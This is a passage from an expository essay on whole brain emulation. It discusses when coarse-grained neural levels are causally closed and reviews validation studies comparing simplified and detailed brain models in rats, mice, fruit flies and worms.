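- **Difference of scale:** the parts are much smaller or faster than the whole.
- **Closure:** once the coarse state is known, finer details add nothing to predictions of the next coarse state.
- **Sufficiency:** a model that gets the closed level right meets a stated success criterion.

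A difference of scale does not guarantee closure. If someone wires a Geiger counter to a bell, the decay of a single atom can ring it. Closure also does not require a difference of scale. The box described earlier keeps a running total and lights a lamp when the total is odd. Whether the next total is odd depends only on whether the present one is odd and on the number the user enters. The description in terms of odd and even is therefore closed, though it describes the box at the same scale of size and speed as the description in terms of totals.

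The box also shows that closure does not guarantee sufficiency. A copy that stores only "odd" or "even" will always light the lamp correctly, but it can't report the total.

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, give the more extreme example of a system in which one part is pure random noise. That part is a closed level, because nothing finer helps to predict it, but a model of it would reproduce nothing else about the system. Barnett and Seth (2021), in *Dynamical independence*, use the example of a galaxy. The average position and total momentum of its stars can be predicted perfectly from their current values, but those values do not determine where any particular star will go. A modeller who has found a closed level still has to ask whether it contains enough for the purpose.

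### The mathematics of closure

Let X_t be the fine state of a system at time t, and let f be a function that sorts fine states into groups. The coarse state is Z_t = f(X_t).

The simplest systems are Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. For a Markov chain, closure amounts to a property called strong lumpability. For every pair of groups G and H,

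Σ_{y in H} P(x → y) is the same for every x in G

A Markov chain is strongly lumpable if all the fine states in a group have the same total probability of moving into each other group. The probability of moving to another group then doesn't depend on which state in the current group the system occupies, so the coarse process is a Markov chain wherever the system starts. A chain is weakly lumpable if the coarse process is a Markov chain only for certain starting probabilities.

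Rosas and colleagues use a more general condition, called informational closure, which also covers systems with memory:

I(past of Z; next L steps of Z) = I(past of X; next L steps of Z), for every L

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The condition requires that a complete record of the fine states predict future coarse states no better than a record of the coarse states does.

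Rosas and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call causal closure. Under causal closure, every fine-level difference that affects the coarse future already appears at the coarse level, so someone who wants to control that future can ignore how the fine parts are arranged. In their software analogy, a program sets c = a + b, and the value of c depends on a and b, not on the spin of the electrons in the transistors.

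Their result guarantees the causal interpretation only if X includes everything relevant. If the researcher has left something out, closure shows only that the variables in X add no predictive power. Nobody can yet record everything in a brain, so an experiment could find that spikes are closed with respect to membrane voltage but miss the effect of a chemical that nobody measured.

Barnett and Seth supply a measure of how badly closure fails, called transfer entropy:

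T(X → Z) = H(Z_t | past of Z) − H(Z_t | past of Z and past of X)

H is uncertainty in bits. T is zero if the level is closed, and otherwise it measures how much the fine history improves the forecast. They expect that an arbitrary grouping of a complex system's states will almost certainly fail to be closed. The roadmap's levels follow real parts such as neurons and channels, so they are not arbitrary, but their closure still needs evidence.

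*Mental States as Macrostates Emerging from EEG Dynamics* (2008) applies such ideas to brain recordings, treating mental states as groups of neural states, where the groups form a Markov chain of their own.

### A chain with four states

Suppose a system has four states. States a and b form group A, and states c and d form group B. Whenever the system is in c or d, it returns to A at the next step with probability one half.

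If a and b each move to B with probability 0.2, the grouping is closed. Someone who knows the system is in A can predict the next group as well as someone who knows whether it is in a or b.

Now suppose instead that b passes to B with probability 0.6. If a and b are equally likely, the overall probability of passing from A to B is 0.4. The uncertainty of an event with probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

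An observer who knows only that the system is in A has an uncertainty of H(0.4), or about 0.97 bits. Knowing the exact state reduces this on average to the mean of H(0.2) and H(0.6), or about 0.85 bits. The reduction is about 0.12 bits, roughly an eighth of the original uncertainty.

Whether the difference between a and b shows up in the coarse record depends on how the system moves between them. Suppose it mixes them at every step, so that whenever it is in A, it is equally likely to be in a or b. The record then looks exactly like that of a simple process that leaves A with probability 0.4, which is a case of weak lumpability. A copy that used 0.4 would produce every coarse history with the right probability, and would fail only if something upset the balance between a and b. For example, if a drug kept the system in b, the true probability of leaving A would rise to 0.6, but the copy would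 still use 0.4.

Suppose instead that the system never moves directly between a and b. The longer it stays in A, the more likely it is to be in a. After one step without leaving, the odds on a are 2 to 1 and the probability of leaving falls from 0.4 to about 0.33. After two steps, the odds are 4 to 1 and the probability is 0.28. The coarse record now has a memory, so a modeller could recover some of the missing detail by tracking how long the system has been in A.

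A good fit to coarse data therefore does not establish closure. Researchers also have to check whether the coarse future changes when the fine state does, ideally by changing the fine state themselves.

### How many channels make a reliable average

How well the smooth averages in the Hodgkin-Huxley equations stand in for channels that open and close at random depends on the number of channels. If a patch of membrane has N independent channels, each open with probability p, the typical fluctuation in the number open, as a fraction of the average, is

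√((1 − p) / (pN))

If the channels are open half the time, the relative fluctuation in the number of open channels is 1/√N, where N is the number of channels in the patch. This is about 3 percent for 1,000 channels and about 32 percent for 10. The smooth equations are therefore good only for large patches.

A modeller doesn't have to follow each channel in a small patch. Ten channels can be open or closed in 2^10 = 1,024 arrangements, but there are only 11 possible counts of how many are open. If the channels are identical and independent and experience the same voltage, then at any given voltage the current count is enough to determine how fast it tends to rise or fall, regardless of which channels are open. Let α be the rate at which a closed channel opens and β the rate at which an open one closes. With n of N channels open, the count rises at rate (N − n)α and falls at rate nβ. The modeller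 can track the count, or add random noise of the right size to the average, and either takes far less computation than a molecular model. The count might not be enough if neighbouring channels influence one another.

### Chaos and the brain's own noise

Chaos makes small errors grow. If an error in a brain model grew tenfold every tenth of a second, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would keep the model on track for only another three tenths of a second. A finer level of emulation would not solve this, since even a copy of every molecule would diverge from the original after a tiny disturbance.

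But chaos doesn't show that a level isn't closed, because a model with exactly the right rules at that level can still make wrong predictions if its starting state is slightly off.

Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard, that a model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise, allows for chaos but needs tightening, because a steady error accumulates faster than random noise. Suppose that at each step noise moves some quantity up or down by 1 unit, while the model's error always moves it up by 0.1 units. After 100 steps, the noise will typically have moved the quantity by about √100 = 10 units, and the error will also have moved it by 10. After 10,000 steps, the noise will typically have moved it by about 100 units and the error by 1,000. Many quantities in the body have feedback that corrects such drifts, but a modeller can't assume that all of them do. A safer test is whether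 the model gives whole histories the right probabilities, rather than whether its error at each moment is small.

### The case for separation

People lose neurons, run fevers, hit their heads and replace most of the proteins in their brains, and they usually remain recognisably themselves. This is good evidence that most molecular detail is irrelevant to behaviour. It is weaker evidence for any particular cut-off, because ordinary wear is mostly random, and an organised change in the same molecules, such as the one an anaesthetic causes, can have a very large effect.

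Robin Hanson, an economist who took part in the 2007 workshop, offers a more general reason in *Signal Mappers Decouple*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. He defines a signal processor as something designed to maintain some relation between its inputs and outputs. Like any physical object, it has vastly more degrees of freedom, or ways in which its state can vary, than the signals use. If the extra ones leaked into the signals, the device would work poorly, so its designer must keep them separate. Hanson argues that evolution designed brains to process signals and so must have done the same. An emulator would then need to find only the brain's signal dimensions and how each part maps inputs to outputs. He allows that some signal processors use random inputs, but considers this a rare exception.

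Hanson was answering Timothy Lee, who had compared brains to the weather. Small errors in a weather model grow until the forecast is useless, and Lee expected small errors in models of neurons to do the same. Hanson replied that nothing designed the weather to process signals, so nothing decoupled its large-scale behaviour from the small details. The softer standard provides another answer, because a weather model that gets next month's storms wrong can still describe the region's climate well. Likewise, an emulation could get a person's next sentence wrong and still be a good model of the person, as long as its errors did not gradually change their character.

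Hanson's evidence is that about 200,000 people used artificial ears that did not simulate the ear's biology in detail, and that people on moderate doses of drugs can still do most of what their jobs require. He says he wants emulations that can replace human workers, for which "we don't need exact replicas", so his evidence concerns the ability to fill a social role. For someone who wants a copy of a particular person, the drug evidence counts against leaving out the chemistry, because if a chemical changes how a person feels and decides, a model without that chemical is not closed.

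Lee (2011), in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, objects that engineers did not make artificial ears by scanning natural ones. They already knew how to turn sound into electrical signals and built a new device to do it, whereas nobody has a comparable understanding of what the brain does. This is a fair objection to the example, but Hanson replies that his proposal requires only a good signal-processing model of each type of cell, not an understanding of the whole brain.

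Lee also argues that there is no reason to expect evolution to favor systems that are easy to simulate. He points to protein folding, which was very hard to compute even though biologists knew the components and much of the chemistry. This example is weaker now that DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict the folded shapes of a great many proteins. But AlphaFold learned from known structures and does not reproduce the process of folding, so in the roadmap's terms it is closer to a simulation than to an emulation. Lee's argument is also about how much computation a system requires, and a brain could have a closed level that still required too much computation to run.

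Another critic, writing at Econlib (2012), complained that Hanson uses "signal processor" so broadly that a rock counts as one, since it warms and cools in response to other objects. If everything is a signal processor, being one can't be a reason to expect decoupling. But the definition in *Signal Mappers Decouple* requires that a system be designed to produce a particular relation between inputs and outputs, which excludes rocks.

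An evolved electronic circuit is a harder case for Hanson. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used artificial evolution to configure a reprogrammable chip to tell two tones apart, scoring each candidate by how well it worked on real hardware. The final circuit succeeded, but some of its cells affected its performance even though no wired path linked them to the part that produced the output. Selection for processing a signal had produced a circuit that used physical details an ordinary designer would have kept out.

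The circuit shows that selection does not always lead to decoupling, but Thompson's method did not reward circuits for working on many different chips. Brains have to work as they grow, as their temperature changes, and in bodies that differ, so selection should favour designs that do not depend on delicate physical details. Hanson's argument therefore gives some reason to expect a cut-off in the brain, but it does not establish where the cut-off is, and some fine details may still affect the brain's signals.

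### The case against separation

Sandberg and Bostrom themselves raise an experimental objection. Houweling and Brecht reported in 2008 that stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's sensory decisions, so a very small disturbance can sometimes change what the whole animal does.

This counts against models that average over groups of neurons, because the average barely changes when one cell fires, but not against models that represent every neuron's spikes, since these could include the stimulated neuron. Extending the argument to molecules requires the further claim that a few molecules can determine whether a neuron fires, which is plausible when the voltage is close to the threshold. But if the molecules act at random, a model with the right probability of firing would still behave as the original might have done. The argument works against such a model only if the state of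 the molecules carries information that the model lacks, such as a trace of the neuron's past activity.

The neuroscientists Milinkovic and Aru raise a more sweeping objection in *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*. They are mainly concerned with consciousness, but their argument rests on a claim about how brains compute in general. According to New Savanna (2025), they appeal to three features of brains: brains combine discrete spikes with continuous chemical and electrical fields; processes at different scales are so intertwined that no algorithm can be separated from its physical implementation; and limits on energy shape how the brain learns and computes. Closer To Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru’s Biological Computationalism* summarizes their position as the claim that in biology "the substrate is the algorithm".

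If "scale-inseparable" means that no coarse level of the brain is closed, it is a strong claim, and the three features do not establish it. Digital computers can approximate continuous quantities, and level 5 models use continuous voltages that produce spikes without a threshold rule. Spikes and fields can influence each other without preventing a coarse level from being closed, provided the model includes both. In a laser, the atoms and the light act on each other, but physicists can still eliminate the atoms from the equations. Energy limits may explain why the brain computes as it does, but a model can reproduce the result without the same limits. It would need to represent energy explicitly only if changes in the supply affect activity from moment to moment.

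The theory itself gives a weak reason to expect scale separation. According to Closer To Truth, Milinkovic and Aru think that a shortage of energy forces the brain to rely partly on coarse-graining. A brain that summarises its own fine details may be easier to summarise from outside. But it could use coarse summaries and still let finer details affect what happens next.

Other critics accept part of the theory. Steven Novella, a neurologist writing for The NESS (2025), thinks it makes a good contribution but that the wider debate is mainly about degree. SelfAwarePatterns' *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) likes the term "biological computation", which acknowledges that brains compute differently from ordinary computers. But it repeats the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau's question: why should the physical material be essential for consciousness when it isn't for other things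 the body does, such as controlling movement? Milinkovic and Aru could answer that scales are inseparable in movement control too, but then they would need to show it there, where experiments are much easier.

Transfer entropy could make the dispute testable by measuring how much finer detail improves predictions. Supporters of inseparability should expect a meaningful improvement at every level tested, while their opponents should expect the improvement to become negligible at some level.

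### What follows if a level fails

Sandberg and Bostrom say that a demonstration that there is no cut-off would show that whole brain emulation is infeasible. They argue that if smaller scales have an important causal influence, a model at a larger scale does not contain everything that drives its behaviour, and so cannot be an emulation.

No single experiment could demonstrate this. If spikes and synapses turned out not to be closed, the modeller could try compartments, then concentrations, then molecules. A description that leaves nothing out is closed automatically, because there is nothing finer left to add. The claim that there is a cut-off somewhere is therefore very hard to refute. A version that can fail has to name a level, a criterion, a tolerance and a range of conditions. For example:

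*In a healthy waking brain, details finer than level 5 improve predictions of the next level 5 state by less than a stated number of bits, and a copy that matches the level 5 dynamics to this accuracy meets criterion 5.*

Researchers could refute the closure claim by finding brain states that match at level 5 but later differ measurably at that level. They could refute the sufficiency claim with a copy that matches the brain at level 5 but lacks the person's memories.

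Evidence for closure can build up in steps. Barnett and Seth prove that if compartments are closed with respect to molecules, and spikes are closed with respect to compartments, then spikes are closed with respect to molecules. But when one level isn't closed, a coarser level still can be. Suppose we describe the box with the running total by whether the total is odd and which hundred it falls in. This description is not closed, since adding 5 only sometimes takes the total into the next hundred. The coarser description, odd or even, is closed. In the brain, a coarser closed level would probably contain too little detail to copy a particular person, so when a level isn't closed, we will usually have to look at finer ones.

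The search does not always have to move down a whole level. If a single chemical accounts for the missing influence, the modeller can add that chemical to a network of spiking neurons. If the missing details are random, a noise term may be enough.

The roadmap's conclusion would follow only if each addition exposed another important influence, all the way down to single molecules. An emulation would then be possible in principle, but no computer that anyone knows how to build could run it. By the roadmap's estimates, even level 6 needs several million times the speed of El Capitan, and level 10 needs 10^18 times more than that.

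## Testing a level against finer models and living animals

Sandberg and Bostrom devote one page of their roadmap to validation. They compare neuroscience to the early days of software, when programmers fixed errors as they turned up, and argue that large projects will need systematic tests. They mainly propose simulating the same piece of brain at several resolutions and comparing the results. Ideally, one version would be a "gold standard" model at the highest possible resolution. Modellers could simplify it step by step until the results changed noticeably, to find out which details do not matter for larger-scale behaviour.

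They also want artificial data with a known answer, which they call "phantom datasets". A program called NETMORPH grows simulated neurons with branches and connections. Researchers can cut the simulated tissue into virtual slices, run their reconstruction software on the slices, and check whether it recovers the known circuit.

If a coarse model matches the finer one it is tested against, the details that separate them make little difference in the finer model. The comparison cannot show whether the details missing from both models matter. Experiments on living animals can, but they are less precise, because nobody can record everything in a living brain or restart it from exactly the same state.

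A good test also includes conditions that the modellers did not use to fit the coarse model. The copy of the four-state chain, for example, matched the original's coarse record until a drug was given.

### Replacing branched neurons with points

In 2015 the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss research programme, published a detailed reconstruction of a small column of rat sensory cortex. It contains 31,346 neurons with realistic branches and ion channels, so it is a level 5 model. In *Automated point-neuron simplification of data-driven microcircuit models*, Rössert, Pozzorini and colleagues (2016) replaced each of these neurons with a point neuron, then repeated many of the virtual experiments the project had used to check the original.

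They began by moving every synapse from its place on the dendrites to the cell body. A signal that starts far out on a dendrite arrives at the cell body weaker and more spread out in time than one that starts nearby. To make up for this, they passed each synaptic current through a filter:

τ di_soma/dt = −i_soma + w i_syn

Here i_syn is the current the synapse produces, and i_soma is the current the cell body receives. The weight w sets how much the signal shrinks, and τ sets how much it spreads in time. In large pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, signals from the most distant branches had to shrink by more than 90 percent, and τ reached 35 milliseconds.

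Next, Rössert and colleagues fitted a generalized integrate-and-fire model to each cell. This is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron in which each spike also leaves behind a current and a change in threshold that soon fade. Each fit had 14 parameters. They used 240 seconds of simulated activity per cell, at three strengths of background input, and kept 60 of those seconds for testing only. The middle strength was the "operating point", a state that resembles the cortex of a living animal. About 20 percent of the fits failed or performed badly, so they gave each of those 6,412 cells the model of a randomly chosen, successfully fitted cell of the same type.

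They also ran the intermediate versions, which helps show where the errors come from. The detailed circuit switches from irregular activity to synchronised bursts when the calcium concentration around the cells reaches about 1.3 millimolar. Moving the synapses without the filter raised this threshold to 1.35 and added fast oscillations that the original did not have. The filter corrected both. For this measure, the dendrites matter mostly because they weaken and delay signals, which a simple formula can reproduce.

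| Measure | Detailed circuit | Point-neuron circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to synchronised bursts | At about 1.3 millimolar calcium | Nearly the same |
| Order and timing of responses to a bent whisker | Reference | Similar |
| Peak response at the centre to a burst of sensory input | Reference | 25 percent lower |
| Response at the edge of the circuit | Grows with the number of active input fibres | Almost no growth below 1.25 millimolar calcium |
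| Distance over which correlations fall to 37 percent | 284 micrometres | 176 micrometres |
| Precisely timed patterns across three neurons | Present | Present but much rarer |
| Activity between bursts | Falls to about zero | Stays above zero |

If correlation falls off exponentially with distance, two groups of cells 300 micrometres apart keep about 35 percent of their short-range correlation in the detailed circuit but only about 18 percent in the simplified one. The simplified circuit also produced fewer timed patterns, but this was easier to fix. The patterns became more frequent than in the detailed circuit once the simulated calcium came within 0.02 millimolar of the level at which the circuit synchronises.

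Rössert and colleagues say the weaker correlations might be a shortcoming of point neurons in general or only of their own method. Their filter is linear, so by their own account it cannot reproduce computations in which neighbouring synapses amplify each other. But a fifth of the cells also had borrowed parameters, and some of these fired at more than 150 spikes a second, which the team attributes to the failed fits.

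The result supports level 4 for average activity and response timing near the operating point. The match got worse away from that point, and with weaker background input the point neurons fired more than the detailed ones. A brain moves between very different states every day, and even criterion 3 requires a substantial range of activity. A modeller would need either point neurons that stay accurate across all these states or a different set for each.

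Rössert and colleagues also list features of a real brain that the detailed circuit still lacked, including direct electrical connections between cells, long-term changes in synapses, and glial cells (brain cells other than neurons). The comparison therefore cannot show whether these features matter.

### Mouse visual cortex at two resolutions

In 2020 the Allen Institute released a model of the mouse's primary visual cortex with about 230,000 neurons. Its two versions have identical connections, but one uses point neurons throughout, and the other has branched neurons with ion channels in its central core and simpler neurons around it. The modellers ran both versions on visual stimuli and compared the activity with recordings from awake mice.

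In a written discussion of a conference talk on this work, *Towards multipurpose bio-realistic models of cortical circuits* (2020), one of the modellers reported that the two versions "performed similarly on the metrics we tested", which mainly concerned how firing rates are distributed across cells.

This agreement is encouraging for level 4, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the modellers adjusted the strengths of connections until the activity resembled the recordings. Two models tuned to the same target will tend to agree about that target. Agreement about something nobody had tuned, such as the effect of silencing one type of cell, would be more informative.

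A 2025 conference abstract, *From point neurons to biophysically detailed networks*, goes in the opposite direction, describing a way to turn the point-neuron version into a detailed one. The researchers calculate a scaling factor for each pair of source and target cell types that makes the detailed neurons fire at the same rates as the point neurons. This is a sensible way to build a large model, but it guarantees that the firing rates agree, so their agreement can't be used to judge whether the detail was necessary. The abstract also reports point-neuron fits for 6,460 mouse and human cells. Models fitted to simple steps of current predicted the response to noisy input better than models fitted to noise predicted the response to steps, so a point neuron's accuracy depends on the data used to fit it.

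Researchers tested an earlier Allen Institute model, of 45,000 neurons in layer 4 of the same cortex, more stringently. They compared it with experiments that included optogenetic perturbations, in which light switches genetically modified neurons on or off. The detailed model reproduced a variety of the observations. An extremely simplified version still did satisfactorily on many measures, though its numerical agreement with the experiments was worse. The agreement depended most on the rules for which neurons connect to which. For firing rates in visual cortex, getting these connection rules right may matter more than modeling the shape of each neuron.

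### Copying one neuron

The circuits above contain thousands of cells, and errors in individual cells can cancel out in an average. *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020) measured how large an artificial neural network has to be to copy a single cell.

They first tried the method on an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses, whose workings they already knew. They trained the network on 5,000 seconds of simulated input and output to predict, for each millisecond, whether the neuron would fire. A network with a single hidden unit was enough. Its learned weights were positive for excitatory inputs and negative for inhibitory ones, and they shrank exponentially for inputs further in the past. An integrate-and-fire neuron works the same way, so the method had recovered the right answer.

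Then they used a detailed model of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of rat cortex. They tried many ordinary networks, both deep and wide, but none fit well. A convolutional network, which applies the same learned filters at every moment in time, did fit well with seven layers of 128 channels each. It predicted 94.6 percent of the variance in the voltage at the cell body and ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed model.

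The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), reports that a network needs five to eight layers to copy the cell, but that one hidden layer is enough when the cell's NMDA receptors are removed. Most of the extra complexity therefore came from interactions between neighbouring synapses, which a point neuron cannot represent.

Beniaguev and colleagues report a score of 0.9911 for spike prediction, which is the probability that the network gives a higher rating to a random millisecond with a spike than to a random millisecond without one. Because spikes are rare, a network with a high score can still predict many false ones. If a neuron fires once a second and the network wrongly predicts a spike in 0.2 percent of the empty milliseconds, it produces about two false spikes for every real one. Many of these may fall close to a real spike, where they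 do less harm, but a brain model built from such networks could still accumulate errors that the score does not measure.

The experiment is evidence against the simplest kind of level 4 model, at least when the aim is to predict one cell's spikes to the millisecond. But it does not show that an emulation needs compartments, since the network has none. An emulation might instead be made of whole neurons, each with a more complicated rule than a point neuron has. The network only simulates the cell, because its channels need not correspond to anything inside the dendrites. But a model whose smallest parts are whole neurons can still be an emulation at the level of whole neurons.

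This evidence is limited because the copied cell was itself a model, and its inputs were random and spread evenly over its branches. A real neuron may receive its inputs in clusters, which would trigger the NMDA effect more often. The network was also trained to copy a cell with fixed synapses, so it may no longer be a good copy if learning changes the cell's synapses.

### A whole fly brain with identical neurons

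No method yet records every spike in the whole brain of any animal. Zanichelli and colleagues set the threshold at recording more than 90 percent of neurons at once, and nobody has reached that even in the smallest nervous systems. Tests against living animals therefore use partial evidence, such as which neurons respond to a taste or whether the animal moves.

One of the boldest tests comes from Philip Shiu, who later became one of the authors of the 2025 report on brain emulation. In 2024 he and his colleagues published *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, a model of the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, with more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, describes how little the model assumes beyond the wiring. Every neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit with the same resting voltage,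 threshold, time constant and delay. The strength of a connection is

w_ij = c × s_j × n_ij

where n_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, and s_j is +1 if neuron j excites its targets and −1 if it inhibits them. The constant c is the same for the entire brain, and the team found its value by trial and error.

As Mineault points out, the connectome doesn't include the delays or the electrical properties. The model used a single value for each, so there was no strong reason to expect it to work.

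When Shiu and colleagues activated the fly's sugar-sensing neurons in the model, it predicted which neurons respond to sugar and which the fly needs to start feeding. They also used the model to predict which neurons in the feeding region would drive the motor neurons, then tested those predictions by activating the neurons in living flies. Activating touch-sensitive neurons in the model identified the circuit for cleaning the antennae. About nine in ten of the predictions they could check agreed with experiment.

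This supports using level 4, with an accurate connectome, to identify which neurons take part in a fly's feeding and grooming. It gives much less support for using level 4 to predict how strongly or when those neurons fire. Two features of the test also make the success rate hard to interpret.

One problem is the lack of a baseline. Most neurons in a fly's brain do not respond to sugar, so a model that predicted no response from any of them would be right about most of them. A success rate should therefore be compared with that of a much simpler method on the same predictions. A useful control is the same model with its connections shuffled but each neuron's number of synapses unchanged. If the shuffled model does almost as well, the specific wiring explains little of the result.

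The choice of circuit also matters. Feeding involves fairly direct routes from sensors to muscles. A neuron that receives a hundred excitatory synapses from an active group of cells will respond under a wide range of assumed thresholds, so errors in the parameters have little effect. In circuits with many loops, small errors can compound. Mineault notes that fly brains are highly stereotyped and that their function comes mostly from wiring, whereas learning shapes much of the function of mammalian cortex. A method that works for a fly's feeding circuit may not work for a human memory.

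Another weakness of the model is that its neurons are silent unless stimulated, while a living brain is always active. Inhibition cannot make a silent neuron fire less, so the model is unlikely to reproduce any effect that depends on reducing ongoing activity.

### Letting a task fill the gaps

Lappalainen and colleagues also started from the fly's wiring, but they gave different types of neuron different properties. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), they modelled 64 cell types in the pathways that detect motion. Cells of the same type shared parameters, which left fewer than a thousand unknown values. They then used deep learning to adjust those values until the network could detect motion in videos.

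The network was not trained on recordings of neural activity, so recordings could serve as an independent test. The activity of its neurons agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. This is stronger evidence than a match between two models tuned to the same recordings.

The model's neurons pass on continuous signals instead of spikes, as many neurons in the fly's visual system do. This puts the model closer to level 3 of the roadmap than to level 4. Continuous units with the right wiring were enough to model the response properties of these cells, which shows that the right level can differ from one part of the brain to another.

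However, the method depends on knowing what the circuit is for. The researchers knew what to train the network to do because everyone agrees that these pathways detect motion, but nobody can write down the task for most parts of the human brain. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that modellers can build an emulation from parts and local rules without understanding the whole, and this method gives up some of that advantage. It also finds parameters that suit the task, which may not be the ones a particular animal has.

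Mineault reports that a new connectome of a male fruit fly covers the ventral nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, as well as the brain, so modellers can now connect a simulated brain to a simulated body. The connectome prompted a wave of online demonstrations in 2026, some of them widely taken for "uploaded" flies. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could examine did not run a full loop from the senses to movement. In some, the programmers had trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, and in others they had trained the strengths of its connections.

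This is the same problem as with the adjusted output rule in Sandberg and Bostrom's definition. A flexible enough trained part can produce the right behaviour from almost any network underneath. Researchers can test for this by replacing the fly's wiring with random wiring and retraining the controller. Mineault thinks a full loop through an intact connectome is still a research problem.

### The worm's wiring and its signals

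The roundworm *C. elegans* should be the easiest case, because it has only 302 neurons and researchers have had a map of its wiring since the 1980s. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, models based on this wiring, some connected to a virtual body, now reproduce specific behaviours.

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time while imaging the activity of the others. For each of 23,433 pairs of neurons, they measured whether a signal got through, whether it excited or inhibited the receiving neuron, how strong it was and how quickly it arrived. These measurements differed from the predictions of models based on anatomy.

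A mismatch like this could arise because the model has the right connections with the wrong strengths, or because some signals travel by routes that the wiring diagram does not show. Randi and colleagues studied mutant worms with a defect in one kind of chemical release outside synapses, and found that this release explained part of the difference. In many cases a signal passed between neurons with no direct connection, sometimes in less than a second.

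This counts against a model of the worm that contains only neurons and the synapses in the connectome. The failure suggests that the model lacks a kind of connection, not that it needs the finer electrical detail of a lower level on the roadmap. Dividing each neuron into a thousand compartments would not add a missing route between two cells, but adding that route to a network of point neurons might fix the failure.

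The measured responses predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the anatomy did. This suggests that data on how neurons affect one another are more useful for building a worm model than a map showing only where they touch.

Wiring predicts a lot in the fly and falls short in the much smaller worm, but the two tests measured different things. Shiu and colleagues mostly tested predictions of which neurons and behaviours a stimulus would activate, while Randi and colleagues measured the sign, strength and timing of signals between individual pairs of neurons. The fly model might do no better on the second kind of test, which nobody has run on a whole fly brain.

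### Different circuits with the same activity

All these tests compare a model's activity with a reference. But circuits with very different internal properties can produce the same activity. Neuroscientists call this degeneracy, and it means a match doesn't prove that the model's internal properties are correct.

The classic demonstration concerns the pyloric rhythm, a regular pattern of activity that controls part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the circuit that generates this rhythm, varying synapse strengths and neuron properties. Many versions produced almost the same rhythm, even though their synapses and neurons differed widely.

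If many settings work, a modeller emulating a brain may get some of them slightly wrong and still end up with a functioning circuit. Animals probably vary in their settings too. But a modeller cannot work out a particular animal's settings from a recording of its rhythm alone.

A small example shows when this matters. Suppose neuron A has 10 synapses onto neuron B, and B's firing rate is

r_B = g × (10 s r_A − θ), or zero if this is negative

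where s is the strength of each synapse, θ is B's threshold and g is its gain, meaning how steeply its output rises with its input. A researcher records A firing 20 times a second and B firing 10 times a second, and considers three possibilities:

| Version | s | θ | g | r_B when r_A = 20 | r_B when r_A = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 30 |
| Copy P | 0.2 | 20 | 0.5 | 10 | 30 |
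| Copy Q | 0.2 | 30 | 1 | 10 | 50 |

Both copies match the recording. Copy P also matches the original at every other firing rate because its changes cancel exactly, but copy Q's output is wrong whenever A fires faster than it did in the recording. Distinguishing Q from the original therefore requires an experiment that changes A's activity.

Copy P can also fail. Suppose a drug lowers B's threshold by 5 units. With A firing at its original rate of 20, B now fires 15 times a second in the original and 12.5 times in copy P. Two models that are equivalent under ordinary conditions can respond differently to a chemical, an injury or learning, because these may change one parameter and not the others. Eve Marder's group found something similar in crabs. The stomach circuits of different animals had rhythms that looked alike at normal temperatures, but when the group warmed the circuits to extreme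 temperatures, the rhythms broke down in different ways.

A good fit to normal activity cannot by itself establish a level of emulation. A model could fit recorded activity with the wrong parameters at the right level, or with parameters that happen to compensate for a missing level.

### What a connectome determines

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar studied this problem with artificial data, much as the roadmap suggested. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025), they simulated a "teacher" network whose properties they fully knew. They then built a "student" network with the same connections but unknown neuron and synapse properties, and trained it to reproduce the teacher's activity.

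The connectome often constrained the activity very little, so a student with perfect wiring could still behave differently from the teacher. But when the researchers also gave the student recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, its activity matched the teacher's. Their theory also indicates which neurons would be most useful to record.

This gives some support to emulation at the level of neurons and connections, provided that the modeller has recordings as well as a scan. However, the student and teacher followed the same kind of equations, so the right settings always existed. A real brain may have signals that the student's equations leave out, such as those that Randi and colleagues found travelling outside the wiring diagram in the worm. In that case, more recordings may only help the student reproduce the signals' effects under the recorded conditions.

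Good data of both kinds are hard to get. Zanichelli and colleagues call datasets that align structure and function in the same individual "exceptionally rare". The dataset from the cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex is one of them, because researchers recorded tens of thousands of its neurons while the mouse watched videos and then cut the tissue into slices. Passive recordings often don't determine a model's parameters, so Zanichelli and colleagues want experiments that switch particular neurons on and off.

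This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to copy a particular person. The scan destroys the brain, so any recordings must be made beforehand, and they would cover only a tiny fraction of a human brain's neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that mapping will continue to progress faster than recording in large brains, and that modellers will need ways to infer what a neuron does from its structure and molecules. If they are right, the quality of a human emulation will depend heavily on rules learned from other brains.

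They propose starting with small animals, using a "detail-first" strategy in which researchers measure wiring, activity and molecules in the same worm, larval zebrafish or fly, and then find out which details a faithful model needs. This is close to the gold standard of 2008, except that the reference is a real animal. Besides predictions of activity, they want tests of behaviour in a body and of responses to controlled perturbations. The field's first standard benchmarks test how well a model predicts future activity from past activity and a connectome. A purely statistical model could do well on such a benchmark without reproducing any of the causes of that activity.

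### Learning

None of the comparisons between models covered long-term learning. The Blue Brain circuit had no long-term changes in its synapses, the copy of the pyramidal cell had fixed synapses, and Shiu's fly model does not learn from feeding. But criterion 4 requires learning, and an emulation also needs it to remember what happens after the scan.

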